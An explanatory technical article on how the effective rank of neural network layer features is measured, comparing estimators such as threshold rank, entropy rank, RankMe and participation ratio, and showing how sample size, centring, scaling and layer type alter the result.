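# Low effective rank in the late layers of overparameterised neural networks: how it is measured, what causes it and whether it means wasted capacity

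## Feature matrices, rank and the question of unused capacity

The effective rank of a neural network layer is the number of directions in which the layer's outputs vary meaningfully. It is often far smaller than the number of units in the layer. In image classifiers, the gap tends to be widest in the late layers of large networks trained on simple tasks. A layer with several hundred units may produce outputs that vary in about ten directions. This interests engineers because a smaller network might be able to do the same work. A tendency towards low effective rank might also help theorists explain why very large networks predict well on data they were not trained on.

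### A layer and its feature matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. In the notation of *Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024), a layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. Training adjusts W and b, the layer's parameters. Each row of W and its bias form one unit, and the number of units is the layer's width. The most popular activation function, according to the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a function like this between them, two successive layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication plus an offset.

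A layer's feature matrix contains its outputs for n input examples. The matrix has n rows, one per example, and d columns, one per unit. Every measurement of the layer's rank starts from this matrix or from something computed from it.

### Rank, singular values and covariance

In a layer with only three units, each example is a point in three-dimensional space, and the data set is a cloud of points. If the cloud is flat, like a tilted sheet of paper, every point still has three coordinates, but two numbers measured along the sheet are enough to locate it, so the cloud has rank 2.

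A small feature matrix shows the same thing with numbers. The table gives each unit's outputs after subtracting that unit's mean, a step called centring, so each column averages zero.

| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 3 always equals the sum of units 1 and 2, so it adds no new direction. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 2. The rank can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

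The singular value decomposition makes the directions explicit by writing any matrix H as UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors, called singular values, are never negative, and the rank is the number of them above zero. For the table above, they are √12 (about 3.46) along the direction (1, 1, 2), 2 along (1, −1, 0), and 0 along (1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to the sheet.

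Many studies instead use the covariance matrix, which for a centred feature matrix is HᵀH/n. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the other entries measure how much pairs of units vary together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the principal directions, and each equals a squared singular value of H divided by n. In the example they are 3, 1 and 0, so the leading direction accounts for three quarters of the variance. The squaring can affect which directions pass a cut-off, because the first two differ by a factor of 1.7 in singular value but 3 in variance.

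### Why exact rank fails on real features

If the 2 in example A of the table is changed to 2.01, unit 3 is no longer exactly the sum of the other two, and the rank rises from 2 to 3. The third singular value increases from 0 to about 0.004, yet the exact rank counts its direction the same as the one with singular value 3.46.

Real features behave like the altered table. Photographs differ in countless slight ways and computers round their results, so hardly any column is an exact sum of others. Patel and Shwartz Ziv put the point in mathematical terms: the matrices without full rank form a set of measure zero, which means that a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one. (A unit that ReLU has silenced on every example is an exception, since its column is all zeros.)

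*Approximate Matrix Rank* (Richardson, 2024) gives an example of how noise raises a matrix's exact rank and of the usual remedy, which is to count only the singular values above a cut-off. Richardson added random noise to a 9 × 9 matrix of rank 4. The noisy matrix had singular values of about 60, 36, 26 and 20, followed by five between 2.4 and 0.06. None is zero, so the exact rank is 9. Richardson derived a cut-off of 8 from the expected size of the noise, and counting only the values above it gives the original rank of 4.

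That remedy requires knowing how large the noise is. Stewart (1992), in *Determining Rank in the Presence of Error*, made this a general condition, since which values count as small cannot be determined from a decomposition alone and must come from knowledge of the application. Such knowledge is hard to get for a trained network, because there is no clean version of the layer to compare with, and a direction with tiny variance may be noise or may be something that the next layer amplifies and uses. Any effective rank therefore depends on a convention about what to ignore. The threshold rank, for example, counts the singular values or covariance eigenvalues above a chosen cut-off, usually a fraction of the largest.

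### From features to a trained classifier

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.87. Training usually changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

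Weight decay adds to this objective a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. It is the standard example of explicit regularisation, a deliberate restraint on what training can produce. It can have little effect on accuracy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When trained on randomly cropped images, it classified 89.05% of the test images correctly with weight decay and 89.31% without.

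The same network was heavily overparameterised, meaning that it had more parameters than it needed to fit its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p parameters can fit any labelling of n examples of p numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, that is about 103,000 parameters. The small Inception network had 1,649,402. When the experimenters replaced every label with a random one, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. However, parameter count is a poor proxy for the complexity of the resulting function, as Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson adds that many large language models are not overparameterised at all.

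To find out what a layer's features are useful for, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each layer's features separately to predict the original classes. These linear probes do not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error on held-out ImageNet photographs fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot add information about the image, because everything they receive has passed through the earlier ones, but they make the class easier for a linear classifier to predict. A layer's features can therefore span fewer directions than those of the layer before it and still be more useful to the classifier.

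### The puzzle and three readings of it

VGG-19 is an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and three ordinary layers of the kind described above. Its late convolutional layers have 512 filters each. When Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023), the threshold rank in the late layers fell to roughly ten. They calculated this rank by counting the singular values of the sample covariance matrix that were above 0.001 of the largest. For layers with more than 8,000 features, they used a random subset of 8,000.

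The ten logits can vary in at most ten directions, but the hidden layers before them have room for hundreds. The effective rank of these layers still falls to about the number of classes, which calls for an explanation and raises the question of whether the remaining room is wasted. This rank needs careful interpretation because, although each direction below the cut-off has at most a thousandth of the leading direction's variance, five hundred of them could together have half as much variance as the leading direction.

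On the redundancy reading, the network is larger than its task requires, and low rank is a sign of the unused capacity. If so, it should be possible to remove layers or parameters without losing accuracy. For example, a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. If its inputs span only ten dimensions, two smaller matrices can replace it, one reducing 512 numbers to ten and the other expanding ten to 512, with 10,240 weights in total. If a probe on a middle layer already matches the accuracy of the whole network, it may even be possible to drop the later layers.

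Low rank does not by itself prove that a layer's capacity is surplus, though. A layer that receives features in two hundred directions and outputs them in ten has transformed them, and the classifier may depend on that transformation. Researchers can also test for surplus capacity in two ways, by removing layers from a trained network or by training a smaller network from scratch, and the two tests might give different answers for the same network.

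Low rank may be a sign of useful **implicit regularisation**, in which training strongly favours some of the many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, without any explicit penalty. If training tends towards solutions with few directions, and those solutions capture the pattern in the data but not its accidents, then lower rank should come with better generalisation (smaller errors on new data). Experiments in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) are consistent with training tending towards few directions. The effective rank of the feature Gram matrices, which hold the inner products between features, fell sharply during training, and it fell further in larger networks. The measure scales those matrices by the size of the network's weights, so part of the fall may come from the weights and not from the shape of the features.

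The second half is in dispute. Wilson appeals to decades-old bounds under which a model's expected error is, with high probability, at most its training error plus a term that grows with the length of the model's shortest description and shrinks as training examples accumulate. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to such explanations. They argue that classical theorems connect good generalisation with the simplicity of the whole class of models a learning algorithm can choose from, and that no theorem connects it with the simplicity of the one model the algorithm returns. Even if Wilson is right, having only ten directions in the late layers does not guarantee that a network has a short description, because the early layers may hold millions of weights that are hard to compress.

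The reading therefore has to be tested by experiment, and training on random labels is a hard test. Zhang and colleagues proposed in a later version of their paper that any measure used to explain generalisation must differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, since only the first generalises. If the rank were equally low in both networks, it would not meet this requirement.

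Low rank may be a training artefact that mostly reflects settings such as the step size, the optimiser and the scale of the initial weights. If so, changing those settings should change the rank but not the accuracy. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks that started with smaller logits often ended with a lower threshold rank in their logits at comparable accuracy. But the same networks' final layers did worse on out-of-distribution data, which means data from classes or sources absent from training. A difference in rank that leaves accuracy unchanged on one test set may therefore still matter on another.

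These readings can all be true of the same network. Redundancy concerns how much of the network can be removed, implicit regularisation concerns how well it performs on new data, and the artefact reading concerns what caused the low rank. In a single training run, strong weight decay might lower the rank of a late layer, make most of its weights dispensable and improve test accuracy. The readings conflict only over particular claims. For example, if changing the optimiser halves the rank but leaves the test error unchanged, low rank was not the reason that network generalised, though its late layers may still be removable.

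## Ways of turning singular values into a rank

Evidence for any of the three readings depends on a measured rank, which in turn depends on the formula used. The common estimators all start from the spectrum, meaning either the singular values of the feature matrix or the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the small values. For the idealised 512-unit late layer worked through below, they give ranks from 9 to 512.

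In the formulas, σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of a centred feature matrix, largest first, and λ₁, λ₂, … are the covariance eigenvalues. Only the ratios between the values matter, so the squared singular values can replace the eigenvalues.

This section illustrates each formula with the singular values 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.001, which add up to 16.101. Their squares are 100, 25, 1, 0.01 and 0.000001, which add up to about 126.01. None of the singular values is zero, so the exact rank is 5.

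### Counting the values above a cut-off

The threshold rank counts the singular values above τσ₁, where τ is a chosen fraction. With τ = 0.001, the cut-off in the example is 0.01 and the threshold rank is 4. The same τ gives a rank of 3 on the covariance eigenvalues, because the cut-off for the squared singular values is 0.1 and the fourth square is 0.01.

A cutoff of τ on the eigenvalues is equivalent to a cutoff of √τ on the singular values. Masarczyk and colleagues cut the covariance spectrum at 0.001 of its largest value, which excluded every direction whose singular value was below about 3.2% of the largest. Cutting the singular values themselves at 0.001 of the largest would include directions with as little as a thousandth of the variance they required.

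The default cut-off in *torch.linalg.matrix_rank*, a function in the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, is usually much lower. The function sets τ to the larger dimension of the matrix times the machine precision, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the computer can store. In the 32-bit format common in deep learning (float32), this gap is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. If the example's spectrum belongs to a matrix with 500 rows, the cut-off is 500 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × 10, or about 0.0006, and the rank is 5. With 10,000 rows, the cut-off is about 0.012, which excludes the smallest value, and the rank is 4. The rank changes from 5 to 4 at 839 rows. In the 64-bit format, the machine precision is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the rank is 5 for both matrix sizes.

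This default guards against rounding errors, which tend to grow with the size of the matrix, but it is a poor guide to how many directions matter. Even with 10,000 rows, a direction counts towards the rank if it has more than about 1.4 millionths of the leading direction's variance. The function can also count the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, such as the covariance matrix, if the user sets an option. For the example's 5 × 5 covariance matrix, the default τ is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest eigenvalue is 10⁻⁸ of the largest, so the rank is 4 however many examples there were.

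A threshold rank can be from 1 to the smaller dimension of the matrix. Its main weakness is that two nearly equal values count as 1 and 0 if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. It also depends heavily on the largest singular value. If that value in the example grew from 10 to 40 and the others stayed the same, a cut at 0.001 on the eigenvalues would give a rank of 2 instead of 3.

### Counting the values that make up a share

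The variance rank is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ θ(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where θ is a chosen share of the variance, such as 99%. In the example, the first two squares add up to 125, which is 99.2% of the total, so the variance rank at 99% is 2. At 99.9% it is 3.

The variance rank measures how far the features can be compressed. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) draws on the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which states that the smallest squared error in approximating a matrix by one of rank k is the sum of its squared singular values after the kth. A variance rank of 2 at 99% therefore means that two directions are enough to reconstruct the features with at most 1% of their variance missing.

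Little theory guides the choice of share. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, lists retaining 80% or 90% of the variance among the "simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb". *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses the variance rank as its primary measure. It also reports two measures that need no threshold, because any choice of θ is arbitrary.

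Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar estimator in 2020 for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Their measure, srank, uses the singular values without squaring them. As Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, state it, srank is the smallest k for which

σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ (1 − δ)(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

with δ set to 0.01 in both studies. In the example, the first two singular values make up 93.2% of the sum and the first three 99.4%, so srank is 3. The variance rank is lower, although both estimators require 99%, because squaring shrinks the third direction's share from 6.2% to 0.8%.

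Like the variance rank, srank is a whole number between 1 and the smaller dimension of the matrix. Its weakness is that a long tail of tiny singular values can make up much of the sum, so if the tail is noise, most of the singular values srank counts are noise.

### Entropy rank and RankMe

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), had a problem from signal processing in mind. They wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank, but rank jumps from one integer to the next, so methods that work by small improvements cannot minimise it. Their solution was to extend rank to real numbers. They first turn the singular values into shares of their sum, pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and then define

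erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The expression in the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, every non-zero share is 1/k and the entropy is ln k, so the entropy rank is k.

The shares in the example are about 0.621, 0.311, 0.062, 0.006 and 0.00006. They contribute 0.2958, 0.3632, 0.1726, 0.0316 and 0.0006 to the entropy, which totals about 0.864. The exponential of that total is 2.37. The second direction contributes more than the first, even though its singular value is half as large.

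Roy and Vetterli proved that 1 ≤ erank ≤ rank ≤ Q, where Q is the smaller dimension of the matrix. The entropy rank is 1 only if the matrix has a single non-zero singular value, and it equals the exact rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating it leaves the entropy rank unchanged.

They illustrated the definition with the correlation matrix of four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². Its singular values are (1 + |ρ|)², 1 − ρ² (twice) and (1 − |ρ|)². With no correlation, all four are 1 and the entropy rank is 4. At ρ = 0.5 they are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy rank of 3.08, and at ρ = 0.9 the entropy rank is 1.49. The exact rank falls below 4 only when the correlation is perfect.

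The singular values of a correlation matrix are variances, whereas those of a feature matrix are proportional to standard deviations. The difference matters because Roy and Vetterli's argument for calling the effective rank a dimension, which is based on work by Campbell in 1960, treats the σᵢ as variances. They considered R independent random vectors, each with M components, whose variances along their principal directions are proportional to the σᵢ. An expansion of the vectors' product has Mᴿ coefficients, but as R grows, about erankᴿ of them are enough for an approximation whose relative error vanishes. Each vector therefore contributes erank significant dimensions on average. The argument applies to a layer's features if the effective rank is computed from the covariance eigenvalues rather than from the singular values of the feature matrix.

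Both versions are in use. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of brain recordings, applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. In the example, squaring the singular values lowers the entropy rank from 2.37 to 1.72 because it increases the largest value's share from 62% to 79%.

Garrido and colleagues' RankMe uses the singular values without squaring them. It is Roy and Vetterli's formula with a tiny constant ε added to each normalised singular value, so that pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + ε. The constant, typically 10⁻⁷ for float32, keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero and has almost no effect on the result.

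Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for networks that learn from images without labels, where there is no accuracy to monitor. They calculated it on the outputs of the projector, a set of extra layers that such networks use only during training, and found that 25,600 images were enough for a highly accurate estimate. They preferred it to a threshold rank because it needs no cut-off and reflects how evenly the spread is distributed across directions. But they advise using it only to compare runs of the same training method, because other things besides rank affect performance.

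The entropy rank's main weakness is its sensitivity to a long tail of small singular values, especially when it uses unsquared singular values. It also isn't directly related to reconstruction error, so an entropy rank of 2.37 does not mean that two or three directions are enough to reach a given accuracy.

### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio also needs no cut-off:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

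In the example, the participation ratio is 126.01² divided by 10,626, or 1.49. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces the measure to work by Bell and Dean in 1970. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains that physicists use its reciprocal to distinguish a quantum state spread over a whole system from one concentrated on a few sites. Neuroscientists later adopted the participation ratio to measure the dimension of neural activity.

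*Differential Functionalism* also relates the participation ratio (PR) to the exact rank. If r eigenvalues are non-zero, with mean μ and variance s², then PR = r/(1 + s²/μ²). The ratio equals r when these eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 as they become more uneven. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes how the ratio falls gradually from n towards n − 1 if one of n equal eigenvalues shrinks without reaching zero. Most studies use eigenvalues, but *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) applies the same formula to unsquared singular values, which would raise the example's result to 2.06.

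The stable rank compares the total variance with the variance of the leading direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁².

The stable rank in the example is 126.01/100, or 1.26. It can range from 1 to the exact rank. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) credits the measure to Rudelson and Vershynin (2007) and notes that it is particularly sensitive to a single dominant direction. It does not depend on how the remaining variance is distributed. For example, the eigenvalues 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 1, 0 both give a stable rank of 2, although the second set has variance in three directions instead of two. The participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.67.

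Del Giudice shows that these estimators belong to one family. Let qᵢ be each eigenvalue's share of the total variance. For a chosen number a, define

Nₐ = (Σ qᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)).

Setting a = 0 gives the exact rank, and a = 2 gives the participation ratio. The result approaches the entropy rank on eigenvalues as a approaches 1, and the stable rank as a grows without limit. A larger a puts more weight on the large eigenvalues, so the result falls or stays the same as a increases. In the example, it is 5 at a = 0, 1.72 in the limit as a approaches 1, 1.49 at a = 2 and 1.26 in the limit of large a.

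The differences can be large on real data. In a tutorial, Del Giudice analysed 30 personality scores from 617,180 people in the United States. For their correlation matrix, the entropy rank was 17.47, the participation ratio was 10.78 and the stable rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest) was 4.44. Del Giudice recommends the entropy rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes.

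### A spectrum like that of a late layer

Suppose a layer with 512 units has learned to separate ten classes, and the features of each class lie close to a single point. Ten points span at most nine directions after centring. If the differences between classes contribute a variance of 1 in each of these nine directions, and noise adds 0.0005 in all 512 directions, the covariance matrix has nine eigenvalues of 1.0005 and 503 of 0.0005. The table compares the estimators on this spectrum and on the small example.

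| Estimator | Values used | Small example | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | either | 5 | 512 |
| Threshold rank, τ = 0.001 | singular values | 4 | 512 |
| Threshold rank, τ = 0.001 | eigenvalues | 3 | 9 |
| Variance rank, 95% | eigenvalues | 2 | 9 |
| Variance rank, 99% | eigenvalues | 2 | 327 |
| srank, δ = 0.01 | singular values | 3 | 503 |
| Entropy rank | singular values | 2.37 | 167 |
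| Entropy rank | eigenvalues | 1.72 | 11.4 |
| Participation ratio | singular values | 2.06 | 44.3 |
| Participation ratio | eigenvalues | 1.49 | 9.5 |
| Stable rank | eigenvalues | 1.26 | 9.3 |

The estimates disagree mostly because some estimators square the singular values and others don't. Each of the nine strong directions has 2,001 times the variance of a weak one, but only about 45 times its singular value. The 503 weak directions hold 2.7% of the variance but make up 55.5% of the sum of the singular values. An estimator that uses unsquared singular values therefore gives more weight to the noise than to the classes.

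When a spectrum consists of two groups, with equal values within each group, its entropy rank is the weighted geometric mean of the group sizes multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. The weights are the groups' shares of the spectrum's total, and the factor is larger when those shares are more even. For the eigenvalues, the mean is 9^0.973 × 503^0.027, or about 10.0, and the factor is 1.13, which gives an entropy rank of 11.4. For the singular values, the mean is 9^0.445 × 503^0.555, or about 84, and the factor is 1.99, which gives 167.

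The variance rank can still depend on the tail, even though it squares the singular values. The nine strong directions hold 97.3% of the variance, which is enough to meet a 95% threshold. Reaching 99% takes another 318 directions, because each adds only about 0.005% of the total. The same layer would therefore appear to have collapsed to about the number of classes at a 95% threshold, but to use well over half of its directions at 99%.

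The threshold rank on eigenvalues is robust here because the spectrum has a wide gap, so any τ from 0.0005 to just below 1 gives 9. The small example has no such gap between its larger values, and its rank falls from 3 at τ = 0.001 to 2 at τ = 0.1. Even with a wide gap, the rank is unstable when the cut-off lies close to the noise. If the noise variance rose from 0.0005 to 0.0011, the threshold rank at τ = 0.001 would jump from 9 to 512, although the nine strong directions would still account for 94% of the variance.

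### One name for several formulas

Researchers use the name "effective rank" for at least five of the estimators in the table. Roy and Vetterli gave it to the entropy rank of whatever matrix they were studying, which for the late layer's feature matrix is 167. *NeuroLens* uses it for the entropy rank computed from covariance eigenvalues (11.4), *Differential Functionalism* for the participation ratio (9.5), and Gulcehre and colleagues for srank (503).

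Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, use "effective rank" to mean the variance rank at 95%, though they cite Roy and Vetterli, whose formula has no such threshold. The 95% definition gives 9 for the late-layer spectrum. Kim, Kim and colleagues then divide the rank by its maximum possible value. In one of their small image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, this normalised rank was 0.375 for the 128 features entering the final classification layer, which corresponds to 48 directions.

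Abbreviations can also mislead. *Representations Have Trajectories* uses "srank" for the stable rank, which is 9.3 on the late-layer spectrum, while Kumar and colleagues use it for a different measure, which is 503 on the same spectrum. A reported rank is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, any threshold, and the matrix the singular values came from.

### Matching the estimator to the question

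The variance rank is a natural starting point for an engineer who wants to replace a layer with a narrower one, because it limits the reconstruction error. The engineer still has to check the smaller network's accuracy, since the error measure treats all variance as equally important. PyTorch's default tolerance is appropriate for finding out whether columns are redundant up to rounding error.

A threshold rank on eigenvalues suits comparisons with the number of classes if the spectrum has a clear gap and the result stays the same over a wide range of cut-offs. The entropy rank and the participation ratio are better for tracking gradual changes between layers or during training, because they do not jump when one value crosses a cut-off. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, these two measures often agree on the direction of a change but can disagree on its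 size when the spectrum has a heavy tail. The stable rank is useful for checking whether one direction dominates. If the features are uncentred, that direction may be the mean.

None of these estimators gives the number of coordinates needed to describe a curved cloud of points. If points lie evenly around a circle, one number, the angle, locates each of them, but their covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues, so every estimator in the table gives 2. Del Giudice calls the number of coordinates needed the intrinsic dimensionality and treats it as a separate concept. Del Giudice also warns against inferring a shape from an effective dimension, because an ellipsoid with an entropy rank of exactly 2 can extend in all three directions and look nothing like a flat disc.

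Small singular values matter more when assessing what a linear probe could learn from a layer, because a probe can give a large weight to a weak direction. A probe cannot create new directions, though, and Garrido and colleagues point out that the rank of its output is at most the rank of its input plus one for the bias. This is a reason to prefer an estimator such as RankMe, which includes weak directions, although it cannot separate weak signals from noise.

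Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, compared two versions of the entropy rank, RankMe and one based on squared singular values, on seven video and multimodal models. They used each version to choose a layer without labels, then measured how far that layer fell short of the best one in classification and clustering. Over 21 comparisons, the average shortfall was 1.43 percentage points with RankMe and 3.99 with the squared version. The squared version therefore did worse than always choosing the final layer, which had an average shortfall of 2.49 points. The squared version also centred the features and rescaled every unit to the same variance, so the squaring may not be the only reason for the difference.

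## How data, scaling and centring change a measured rank

The same formula can give a rank near 1 or near 100 for the same layer of the same network, depending on how many inputs the experimenter uses and how they turn the layer's outputs into a matrix.

### The number of examples

When a layer has more units than there are examples (n), its measured rank can be at most n, or n − 1 after centring. With 100 images, the centred activations of a 512-unit layer have a rank of at most 99, whatever the network computes.

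A small sample can lower the measured effective rank well below this limit. Suppose 512 units vary independently, each with variance 1. The true eigenvalues are all 1, so the participation ratio is 512. In a sample of 512 examples, chance correlations make some directions look more variable than others, and the sample eigenvalues range from nearly 0 to nearly 4. For d units and n examples, the mean eigenvalue is still 1, but the variance of the eigenvalues is about d/n, so the expected participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/n). With 512 units, that is 256 for 512 examples and 465 for 5,120.

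*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives a more general approximation:

1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/Q + 1/true,

where Q is the number of units sampled from a larger population. It assumes that n, Q and the true participation ratio are large and that no example or unit has unusually large values. The middle term disappears if the experimenter uses every unit of the layer, as is usual with artificial networks.

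Small samples do not explain the low ranks of late layers. With 512 examples, a true participation ratio of 10 is measured as about 9.8, and a true ratio of 400 as about 225. If an early layer has a true ratio of 400 and a late layer 10, the small sample makes a 40-fold drop look like a 23-fold drop.

The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products that pair an example with itself. The paper's corrected estimator averages only over distinct examples. In a test on 4,096-unit layers of the language model Llama 3, the researchers used up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low, although it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern.

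Noise has the opposite effect. If ten directions each have a variance of 1, and noise adds 0.01 in all 512 directions, the participation ratio rises from 10 to 22. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases in a study that averages a language model's features for each token (a word or piece of a word) over many contexts. The variance that causes the noise differed by a factor of 700 between random seeds, so comparing uncorrected ratios would partly mean comparing noise. The study corrected for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and calculating the ratio from the covariance between them, since independent noise in the two halves tends to cancel.

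### Centring

Without centring, HᵀH/n is the covariance matrix plus a term that adds the squared length of the mean vector along one direction. This term is often large after ReLU, because a unit's outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean unless they are all zero.

Suppose a layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the mean lies within those directions and has a squared length nine times the total variance. The stable rank is 100 with centring and about 1.1 without it. Without centring, the entropy rank on singular values falls only to about 58, and the threshold rank on eigenvalues at τ = 0.001 stays at 100. That threshold rank would drop to 1 if the mean's squared length were eleven times the total variance.

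The centred rank is usually the relevant one for judging how many directions the next layer needs, because that layer's biases can reproduce the effect of a constant mean. Uncentred ranks are still common because RankMe's original definition does not include centring.

Centring can change whether a measured rank rises or falls during training. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a learning rate (step size) that was too high. The centred version of RankMe fell in all three runs, by 4.7 to 16.4. The original version rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two runs and fell by 1.5 in the third. Wang notes that researchers rarely report whether their code centres the features.

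### Units and examples of very different size

A few units with very high variance can dominate the measured rank. If 100 units vary independently and one has a standard deviation 100 times that of the rest, the participation ratio is 1.02. Standardising, which divides each unit by its standard deviation, raises it to 100. But it also gives a nearly silent unit, whose output may be mostly rounding error, the same weight as any other. Wang avoids standardising because the differences in variance between units are part of what the rank is meant to measure.

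Wang instead rescaled each row so that every token's features had the same overall size. The table shows the effect on the original Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 units per layer. The matrix had about 31,000 rows, one for each token in a set of held-out texts.

| Layer | Rows rescaled? | Entropy rank, covariance eigenvalues | RankMe, uncentred | RankMe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | no | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
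| 14 of 28 | yes | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last | no | 193 | 771 | 823 |
| Last | yes | 192 | 765 | 818 |

In layer 14, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance. Wang attributes this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few units of many language models. Centring barely affects the result in this layer, but rescaling the rows raises the entropy rank on eigenvalues almost 300-fold. Rescaling hardly changes the last layer's rank because Wang measured it after the model's final normalisation, which had already evened out the sizes of the tokens' features.

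### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each filter, or channel, so an experimenter has to choose the rows and columns of the data matrix. The last convolutional layers of VGG-19 have 512 channels on a 2 × 2 grid for a CIFAR-10 image. Flattening the grid gives one row per image and 2,048 columns. Averaging each channel over the four positions, called global average pooling, leaves 512 columns. Treating each position as a separate example also gives 512 columns, but four times as many rows. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) also mention averaging over the channels at each position, which would leave four columns here.

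These matrices can have different ranks. Suppose a channel detects an edge on the left of some images and on the right of others, so its outputs at two positions are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The flattened features vary along one direction, but their average is always 0.5, so the pooled features have a centred rank of 0. Treating each position as an example restores the variation, because the covariance then includes differences within images as well as between them. The extra rows add less information than the same number of independent examples would, since neighbouring positions share much of their input.

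Flattening also makes it harder to compare layers. The first convolutional layers of VGG-19 have 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, which gives 65,536 columns, 32 times as many as the last convolutional layers. Part of a fall in rank could therefore come from the shrinking grid. Masarczyk and colleagues limited this difference by sampling 8,000 features from the larger layers, but sampling can itself lower the measured rank. By the approximation above, sampling 8,000 units would reduce a participation ratio of 2,000 to about 1,600, even with unlimited examples, but would hardly change a ratio of 10.

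### The point of measurement

A layer's rank can differ before and after its activation function. Suppose two units compute x and −x. Their outputs lie on a line, so the rank is 1. After ReLU, inputs of −1, 0 and 1 give the points (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the rank is 2. In a trained network, the rank can also rise sharply at this step.

The final classification layer also changes the rank, and dividing by the maximum possible rank can make a fall look like a rise. In the small image classifier from Kim and colleagues described earlier, the number of directions fell from 48 to 7 across that layer, but the normalised variance rank at 95% rose from 0.375 to 0.70.

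### Inputs, precision and cut-offs

The choice of inputs matters because a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its features may vary in more directions on test inputs. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues calculated RankMe on training inputs for classification and clustering, while Kim and colleagues used validation images. Wang used the same held-out texts at every stage of training, so any change in rank came from the model.

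Computers also round the features. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, and the rounding errors add noise to the small singular values. Wang added up the covariance in a 64-bit format, which prevents further errors but cannot restore the lost digits. Calculating the covariance in float32 can lose more information, because squaring the singular values makes the small ones even smaller relative to the largest. Directions whose singular values are below about 0.03% of the largest can be lost to rounding error.

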